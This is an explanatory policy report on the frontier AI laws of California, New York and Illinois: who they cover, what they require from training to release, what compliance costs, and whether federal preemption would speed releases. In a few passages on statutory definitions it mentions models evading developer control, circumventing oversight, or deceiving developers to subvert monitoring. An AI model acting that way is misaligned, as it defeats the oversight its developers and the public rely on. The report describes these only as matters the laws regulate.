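# Do state frontier AI laws slow AI developers, and would federal preemption speed them up?

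## The state laws, federal preemption and what counts as drag

State frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three states have passed one. California passed the first in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state.

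The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

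Critics of SB 53 argue that its requirements could burden developers unduly and inhibit innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Responding to that line of argument the same month in *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) accepted that early regulation of a new technology can lock in bad rules, but called the worry speculative so far because the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so neither Trump's view nor Bullock's was based on experience with a frontier AI law.

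### Who the laws cover

Who is regulated depends on two numbers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts an existing model's behavior), so a developer can cross the threshold while improving a model it already has. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of that size, so it can gain that legal status before the model exists. This is because the text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts computing power that the company intends to use.

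The other threshold is $500 million in gross revenue. A frontier developer that exceeded it in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory inside a big corporation can qualify even if its own sales are small. Frontier developers below the threshold still have to publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds as California.

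None of the statutes names a company. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers SB 53 regulates. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the leading companies that would gain if states could no longer regulate AI development. These lists suggest that the group subject to the laws' full requirements is small and rich, though neither comes from a count of training operations. This will become easier to check because Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which become compulsory on January 1, 2027.

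A developer could not avoid the rules just by moving out of California or New York. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company would also have to withhold its model from New Yorkers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers of such models will operate them in those states and everywhere else. Any delay the laws cause would therefore probably be national.

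### What federal preemption means

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2023), divides it into express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied preemption, where courts infer displacement from the statute's structure and purpose. Courts may do so because federal regulation fills a whole field, because nobody could obey both sets of rules, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Supporters of broad preemption usually cite the value of uniform rules and expert federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment and that state governments are closer to the people they regulate.

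An executive order is weaker than a federal statute. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an order cannot displace state law on its own, so an administration would have to argue implied preemption and constitutional theories in court. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so its text would not obstruct a clear federal statute.

How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on the type of preemption. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and leaves more protective state laws in force. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act as an example. States may not adopt pollution standards weaker than the federal one, but they may adopt stricter ones, and they have. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does. *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022), from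 the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, gives the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act as an example.

In the AI debate, a moratorium is a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules in their place. The version Congress considered in 2025 would have replaced state AI regulation "with nothing", in Bullock's words. One precedent for deregulation by preemption is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of the same things. But that act left most state law about aircraft alone, and Bullock objected that the AI moratorium would have reached much further.

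The state acts also contain provisions that could remove some duplication without Congress preempting them. California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer that meets it then satisfies the state's reporting duty. Illinois has a broader clause of this kind, but the federal standard would also have to require independent audits comparable to the state's.

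### The dates

- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records.
- **December 19, 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act.
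- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 took effect.
- **March 27, 2026:** Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the RAISE Act's text and moved it close to California's. The law firm Wiley gives both New York signing dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- **July 6, 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).
- **January 1, 2027:** The RAISE Act and most of the Illinois act take effect.
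- **January 1, 2028:** Illinois's safety framework and audit duties begin.

As of early December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the other two laws have not taken effect. Any effects observed so far can come only from SB 53 or from developers anticipating the other two. Anticipation is plausible, since Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to work out whether they qualify, and to prepare for the transparency duties, before the New York act takes effect. A developer that revised its safety framework this autumn may have had New York in mind, in which case the New York act added to its work in 2026. No developer has yet been through an Illinois audit, and a year without delays under SB 53 would be poor evidence of how long an audit will take.

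The duties have also moved to a later stage of the development process. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability in place before initial training began. A rule like that can delay a training run. SB 53 dropped that requirement and focuses on deployment. California also gave up SB 1047's annual independent audits and 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The deadline has since returned in New York and Illinois, and the audits in Illinois alone.

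New York also softened its bill. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model in New York if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $1 billion in damage. The amended version instead has transparency and reporting rules that follow California's model. So an estimate of drag made in 2024 or mid-2025 may be based on a law that no state enacted.

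### Four kinds of drag

Drag is the extra money, staff time or calendar time that a law causes, compared with what the developer would have done without it. If a company would anyway have written a model card, which describes a model's technical details and safety tests, the drag from the transparency report is only what the law makes it add. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, and New York's made the same finding. Phillips-Robins and Singer observed in July 2025 that leading companies also published model cards, though not consistently.

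Some of the required work was new. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that no major developer at the time carried out and published risk assessments for models it used only internally. The final version of SB 53 requires a large developer to send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential, so this duty is lighter than the draft's, which required public disclosure.

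The baseline is also uncertain. Companies may have started publishing frameworks partly because legislators were debating whether to require them, and a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. A legal duty removes that option. It might barely slow a developer in a year when it would have kept its promises anyway, but slow it considerably when a competitor is about to launch.

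The most obvious kind of drag is the money developers spend on lawyers, outside auditors, any penalties, and the share of the state's administrative expenses that New York and Illinois charge to large developers. These payments would delay a release only if they were large enough to make a company buy less computing power or hire fewer staff than it otherwise would.

Staff time is harder to replace than money because employees have different skills. A lawyer can spend a week on a disclosure statement without delaying any experiment. Researchers who can test whether a model would help someone develop biological weapons are scarcer, and if one spends a week drafting a summary for the state, another test may have to wait.

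The wait delays a release only if it falls on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the release date. Suppose that safety testing takes six weeks after training ends and the transparency report takes two weeks to write. If the developer can draft the report while the tests run, it adds no delay. If drafting can start only after the last result is in, the report could add up to two weeks, or nothing if engineers need those two weeks to prepare the servers. The report's staff cost is the same in all three cases but the delay is not, so estimates of compliance hours cannot stand in for estimates of delay.

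The last kind of drag is a change in what a developer decides to build, release or disclose. A developer might postpone a model because its published framework commits it to a safeguard that is not ready. It might stop using an unreleased model widely inside the company, or write a vaguer framework that is harder to violate. In principle, a smaller firm could keep a training run just under 10^26 operations. These changes may not appear in a compliance budget, and outsiders will rarely learn what the company would otherwise have done. This kind of drag is also the hardest to separate from the laws' benefits. If a developer holds a model back for a month to fix a dangerous fault, the delay counts as drag even though it may be what the legislature wanted.

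### What preemption would save

The effect of preemption on release dates comes down to a subtraction:

*time saved = delay that only state duties cause − delay that the accompanying federal rules add*

Drag includes only delay on the critical path that would disappear without the state law. If a developer would run the same test anyway because its own policy, its customers or another government requires it, repealing the state duty would not remove the test, so any delay it causes is not drag. For a law that has not yet taken effect, drag can only be forecast.

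The time preemption saves is the delay from the state duties it removes minus the delay from any federal duties that come with it, such as a report, audit or review before release. Both kinds of duty count only so far as they delay a release beyond what the developer would have done anyway.

Federal preemption can speed up or delay a model's release, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer would release a model 40 days after training ends if no law applied, and state duties delay the release to day 43. A moratorium without federal rules saves three days. A ceiling statute that replaces the state duties with a federal report that adds two days saves one day. If the statute instead requires a federal review that adds ten days, the model comes out on day 50, a week later than under the state laws. Floor preemption leaves stricter state duties in place, so it can save little time and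 may add some.

The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 is near the moratorium end of this range. According to Just Security, it would displace state reporting duties for frontier developers and place obligations on AI developers only in child safety. Because it would add almost no federal delay, it would save developers about as much time as the state-only delay, however long that proves to be.

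Federal action that would happen with or without preemption should not count as drag from state laws or as a speedup from preemption. The Substack post *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* describes recent White House moves to block frontier model releases "opaquely and unpredictably". Those blocks are federal, so removing SB 53 would not lift them. A bill that overrode state laws and also gave developers a predictable federal process might well speed up releases, but the time saved by the new process would be a benefit of the federal rules, since Congress could create that process without overriding the states.

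## What the three state laws require, from training run to release

Whether a legal duty can delay a model depends partly on when the duty applies. Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue starts training a frontier model in February 2027, uses it internally over the summer, and releases it in October, followed by a much improved version in March 2028. On those dates, the company would be subject to all three laws, including the Illinois duties that begin in 2028.

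### Before and during training

SB 53 governs training through the developer's own safety framework. The developer does not have to complete a checklist before a training run, tell California that a run is starting, describe the planned model or wait for a reply. Under the text of the law that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Two bear directly on training: the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the cybersecurity that protects the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) The others include safeguards, outside evaluators, technical standards, incident response, internal governance and the rules for updating the framework.

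California's SB 53 leaves the choice of security standards, capability thresholds and tests to developers, but a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can owe a civil penalty. If the framework promises a certain level of security before the company trains a model past some capability threshold, doing so without that security breaks state law. The law doesn't otherwise restrict when training may start.

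New York's text is nearly the same. The amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, while California's law uses "approaches". New York's wording may produce a longer document, but New York, like California, sets no minimum level of safety.

A company's duties begin with its first frontier training run, and neither California nor New York gives newcomers a grace period for writing a framework. Read literally, the acts require a rich newcomer to have a published framework on the first day of training. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a pre-training duty, and it matters only for newcomers, since established developers already have frameworks. There may be more newcomers soon. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier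 AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above the threshold but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

New York and Illinois do place a condition on training itself. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's administrative costs. The hypothetical company would therefore have to file before February if any of its training takes place in either state. A developer whose training run is already under way on January 1 would have to file by that date.

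The disclosure statement is mostly about the company rather than the model, and gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 percent or more. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year. In both states a material change to the information triggers an earlier renewal, so a private AI company would presumably have to refile after a funding round that created a new 5 percent owner.

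A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid assessment. Daily penalties for a full year would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company subject to the duty. The penalty clause in both acts refers to a "large frontier model", which neither act defines. The states might also be able to seek the much larger penalties for failing to transmit a required document.

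### Use inside the company

In the summer, the company's engineers start using the model to write code. None of the three acts counts this as deployment, which means making a model available to a third party. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research. So the company can use the model itself and let outside testers evaluate it for months without publishing a transparency report.

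California, New York and Illinois all require a company to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Under California's law, the company can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state agency has to agree to the change.

This duty applies to assessments the company has made, so the amount of work depends on how often the company assesses. It could not easily avoid assessments altogether, because its framework must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it reviews those risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The acts do not define "extensively". If the framework promises a full risk review before most of the staff get access, the engineers have to wait for their colleagues to finish it.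 The state receives a summary and has no part in the decision to use the model.

### Release

The transparency report has the tightest deadline of these duties. A developer must publish it on its own website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model, so it may post the report when the model goes live. The developer does not have to send the report to any agency in advance, or wait between publishing it and deploying the model.

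Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must disclose the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing this information is enough, so the company does not need to write a separate document for each state.

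None of the three acts requires an outside evaluator to test a model before release. A company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and its framework must describe its approach to using them. A company that used none could report that and release the model, unless it had committed to outside testing in its framework.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and they do not need the state's permission to do so. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

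Illinois adds that the summaries must be machine-readable. The start date for this requirement is not entirely clear. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives January 1, 2028 for transparency reporting, but the act sets that date only for the framework and the audit. It sets no start date for the transparency report, which would make the report due from January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. The later date has some support, because the report has to summarize assessments made under the framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028. For the October 2027 release, the disagreement affects only the file format, since California and New York require the same report anyway.

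None of the three acts itself prohibits a developer from releasing a model that its tests have found to be seriously dangerous. California's legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section of SB 53 requires it. The developer can publish the test results and release the model if its framework allows release at the level of risk the tests found, but releasing the model is a violation if the framework rules that out.

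The company could also change the framework. When a large developer makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The 30 days start once the change is made, so the company does not have to wait before relying on it. In principle, it could loosen a commitment in September, release the model in October and publish the explanation a little later. However, the framework must set out how the company revises it, and the company must follow that procedure. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Having to explain publicly why it loosened its safety rules the week before a launch might deter a company more than the penalty would.

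Some people who are wary of heavier regulation support this reliance on companies' own promises. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey compared the three laws and concluded that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The reliance on promises also makes it hard to tell from the laws' text how they affect release dates, because two companies under the same statute can face very different constraints if one has promised more than the other.

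The penalties are small for companies of this size. In California, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even $3 million is 0.6 percent of $500 million. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty sections of all three acts cover only large developers, though smaller ones also have duties.

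### Incidents and reports from employees

A reportable incident can happen at any stage, including during training. The three acts define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
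- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Deception of this kind counts even if nobody gets hurt, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. This is probably the category a developer is most likely to encounter while using a model internally. Theft of weights qualifies under the theft category only once it has injured someone, which is surprising given the laws' emphasis elsewhere on securing weights.

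California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the hypothetical company reached that point at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its New York and Illinois reports would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and its California report by March 16. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

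The report is short. It contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the developer may amend it later. None of the acts requires the developer to stop training, withdraw the model or postpone a release while the agency reads the report, though a developer might well choose to do so if its model had just deceived it.

SB 53 could move this duty to the federal level, because it allows Cal OES to accept an equivalent federal standard. Congress would not have to pass a statute, since Cal OES may designate a federal guidance document as well as a law or regulation. The standard must aim to detect, assess or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California. A developer that declares it will follow the standard and then fails to do so violates California law.

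But the route covers only incident reporting. A company that used it would still have to produce a framework, a transparency report and summaries of internal-use risk under California's law. New York's version is similarly narrow, and a company that uses it must send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it files the original. Illinois's clause covers its entire act, so to qualify, a federal standard must both require audits and address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act's.

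SB 53 makes two further allowances for federal policy. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, aligning them with a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. The legislature would have to make any change.

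California and Illinois also protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or colleagues with power to investigate, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the act. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect from retaliation any employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

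Employees cannot use these channels to veto a release. In California, an employee can ask a court for an injunction, but its purpose is to stop retaliation. An employee's warning could still delay a release if it led the directors to reconsider.

### Later versions and the Illinois audit

In March 2028 the company releases its improved version. A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model needs a new transparency report at or before release, just as a new model does. The acts do not define a substantial modification, so the company must set its own criteria, explain them in its framework, and follow them. A developer that releases small updates every few weeks has reason to avoid overly broad criteria, which would require a report for each update. Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

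By then the Illinois audit duty has begun. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

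The audit covers the section of the act that requires the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries and bans misleading statements, but not the sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

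The audit covers the company's compliance, and the auditor does not have to certify any particular model as safe. The act does not tie the audit to a release, so the company can ship its new version in March even if the auditor has not finished or has found a violation. Ignoring a bad finding would be unwise, though, because Illinois's attorney general receives the redacted report and could sue.

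### Whether any state has to approve a model

These provisions support the claim that none of the three laws requires state approval for training or release, although New York and Illinois do make the disclosure statement a condition of developing and deploying a model. The requirement works like a registration, because neither act lists grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement or makes the developer wait for an answer. The agency decides the form's layout and contents, and it must calculate each developer's share of the costs. Late forms or invoices could cause difficulties for a few weeks around January 1, 2027, but it would be hard to justify fining a company for not submitting a form the agency had not yet issued.

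The table shows which duties could delay training or release as a matter of law, but not how long any of them takes.

| Duty | States and developers | When it applies | Could it hold up training? | Could it hold up release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee | New York, Illinois; large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a model, from January 1, 2027 | Yes, until the company files and pays | Yes, if the statement or payment has lapsed |
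| Safety framework | All three; large developers (Illinois from 2028) | Continuously | Only for a newcomer without one, or if the framework sets conditions on training | Yes, if the company has not met its own conditions |
| Transparency report | All three; all frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | No | Yes, until the company publishes it |
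| Internal-use risk summary | All three; large developers | Every three months or on another schedule | No | No |
| Incident report | All three; all frontier developers | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 24 hours for imminent danger | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections | California, Illinois; all frontier developers, with internal channels at large ones | Continuously | No | No |
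| Independent audit | Illinois; large developers | Every year from 2028 | No | No |

None of the three acts expressly lets the state's attorney general seek a court order blocking a model. The remedy for breaking the developer's duties is a civil penalty. But the acts leave remedies under other laws intact, so a state could still try to use one of those to stop a release.

New York's list of duties is the most likely to grow without a new statute, because the act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and authorizes it to adopt rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as providing information after an incident or submitting frameworks to the state. Those examples all concern information, and nothing in the act expressly lets the office license models. By contrast, SB 53 expressly authorizes Cal OES to adopt only regulations that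 designate a federal standard.

### The stricter terms that legislators dropped

The earlier bills did not require state approval either, but they would have constrained developers in other ways. The example of the hypothetical company shows how much difference those constraints would have made.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, would have required the company to meet several conditions before it started training in February. It would have needed cybersecurity suited to "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have needed the ability to shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. Its safety protocol would have had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the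 company had followed it, with a testing procedure, conditions for a shutdown and senior staff responsible for compliance. The company would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the attorney general.

SB 1047 would also have made the summer's internal use harder. Before using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the company would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would also have prohibited such use, and any public release, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The company would have had to send the attorney general a compliance statement, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first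 using the model in this way or releasing it.

Violations could have cost developers far more under SB 53's predecessor. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model with a $1 billion computing bill, that means up to $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The attorney general could also have sought damages and an injunction. A California Assembly committee analysis was right to call SB 53 "much narrower" than its predecessor and its approach "very light-touch".

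New York dropped a similar prohibition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE bill, required no checklist or audit before training, but it required developers to publish a safety protocol and implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk before deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the bill's ban on unreasonably risky deployments under the heading "Strict Liability", although a developer could presumably have defended itself by arguing the risk was reasonable. The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a launch.

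The original bill also defined deployment more broadly, to include a developer's own use of a model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Under that definition, the company would have needed its protocol and safeguards in place before its engineers started coding with the model in the summer, several months before the October release. The enacted laws instead require the transparency report when outsiders get access.

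The two versions also differ in which companies they cover. The original bill counted a company as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. A well-funded startup with little revenue could meet that test. Under the amended act, it would have only the lighter duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million. The original also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause, so it doesn't cover a distilled model whose own training uses 10^26 operations or fewer.

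New York's amendments loosened parts of the original bill but widened the range of possible harms that a developer must consider in its framework and risk assessments. The original bill set its casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, about twice the amended act's. It also held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended act drops this language and that New York and California now both use a broader standard.

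## The cost of compliance in money and staff

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53, although the law has been in force for eleven months. The public figures are forecasts, and most concern other laws or a bill that legislators later weakened. They suggest that a large developer's own paperwork costs between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $100 million. Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, said in a statement reproduced by the California Legislature that the companies his bill covers spend hundreds of millions.

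### What a developer pays for

The biggest one-off job is writing the safety framework. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, advises companies to form a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff, compare what they already do with what the statute requires, and then draft the document. It also recommends templates for the transparency reports and quarterly summaries, a procedure for handling incidents, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Some of this goes beyond SB 53, which requires large developers to have the channel but doesn't mention working groups or templates. The guide describes what a cautious company would do, and law firms have a financial interest in recommending caution.

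Recurring work depends mostly on how often the company releases models, because each new or substantially modified model needs a report. The company must also prepare quarterly summaries and review its framework every year. Because of the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the law firm Nelson Mullins advises checking press releases, blog posts and investor materials against internal risk assessments, which brings in staff who have nothing to do with safety testing. Incident reporting costs little in a quiet year, but a 72-hour deadline means somebody has to be on call. Another law firm, Burgher Gray, points out in its critique *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that some incidents are hard to diagnose that fast. New York's amended act eases the problem by letting developers correct a report later.

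Legal advice will probably cost the most at the start, when the company is deciding what undefined terms such as "extensively" and "substantially modified" mean for its own models. It can do much of this work once for all three states because their laws are, in Davis Wright Tremaine's words, "substantially harmonized".

State fees are harder to predict. California pays for administration out of general taxes, while New York and Illinois divide their costs among large developers. Both of those states' acts call for "pro rata" shares but don't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on something like revenue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's charge was a late addition to the bill and does not appear in California's law.

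The California Legislature (2025) reported in its floor analysis of SB 53 that Cal OES might spend in the low millions of dollars a year on receiving summaries, reviewing incidents and writing annual reports. If New York's office cost $3 million a year, in line with that estimate, and six large developers split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000. With twelve developers, each would pay $250,000. The actual cost could be higher, because New York's office has more to do than Cal OES. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists enforcement, rulemaking and fee collection among its tasks. Illinois can also recover any shortfall from earlier years. A developer might therefore pay as much in fees as it spends on its own paperwork.

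The Illinois audit has no published price either. The auditor must be financially independent of the developer and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Few firms are likely to meet both conditions at first, so early audits could be expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that mandatory independent audits "would create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", but it gave no figure.

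A developer's expected penalty is the chance of a violation multiplied by the likely penalty for it. A developer with a 5 percent chance each year of owing California $1 million has an expected penalty of $50,000 a year. Three trade groups, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, objected that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. California did not add that grace period, but $1 million is the maximum, and a minor error could cost much less.

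### The published estimates

California's official estimates cover the state's own spending but not what developers would spend. Besides the Cal OES figure, the California Legislature's analysis includes possible costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions, and at least the low hundreds of thousands for the Department of Justice if it hired enforcement staff. It also includes $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to developers' duties.

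The closest thing to an estimate of developers' compliance costs comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), a City Journal op-ed by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute. Rinehart asked leading language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. If an employee costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, compliance would cost roughly $270,000 to $700,000 in the first year and $70,000 to $400,000 in each later year.

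These numbers have limited reliability because no developer had yet complied with such a law, so the language models had no records of actual costs to draw on. The bill Rinehart described was also stricter than the act New York eventually adopted, with regular third-party audits, mandated testing procedures and a ban on "unreasonably" risky models. The estimate should therefore be too high for New York's current law, though it's not clear by how much.

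Under President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculated that this came to 333 hours per company, or about $83,000 at the same staff cost. CCIA, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce all told BIS that its total was far too low. Rinehart also applied the language-model method to this rule and got estimates of 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. The highest figure Rinehart quotes, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, came from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who had no obvious expertise in frontier developers' reporting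 costs.

The reports required by the BIS rule would have resembled the states' quarterly summaries, but companies would also have had to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The rule would not have required them to publish a safety framework. Its cost is therefore only a rough guide to the cost of one part of the state laws.

Supporters of regulation have produced low estimates too. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, calculated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) that the strictest rules then proposed for general-purpose models in Europe would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. It called these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules, so it had as much of a stake in its estimate as the trade groups had in theirs. The calculation covered models trained with 10^24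 to 10^26 operations, whereas the state laws start at 10^26, and the European duties were different from those in the state laws.

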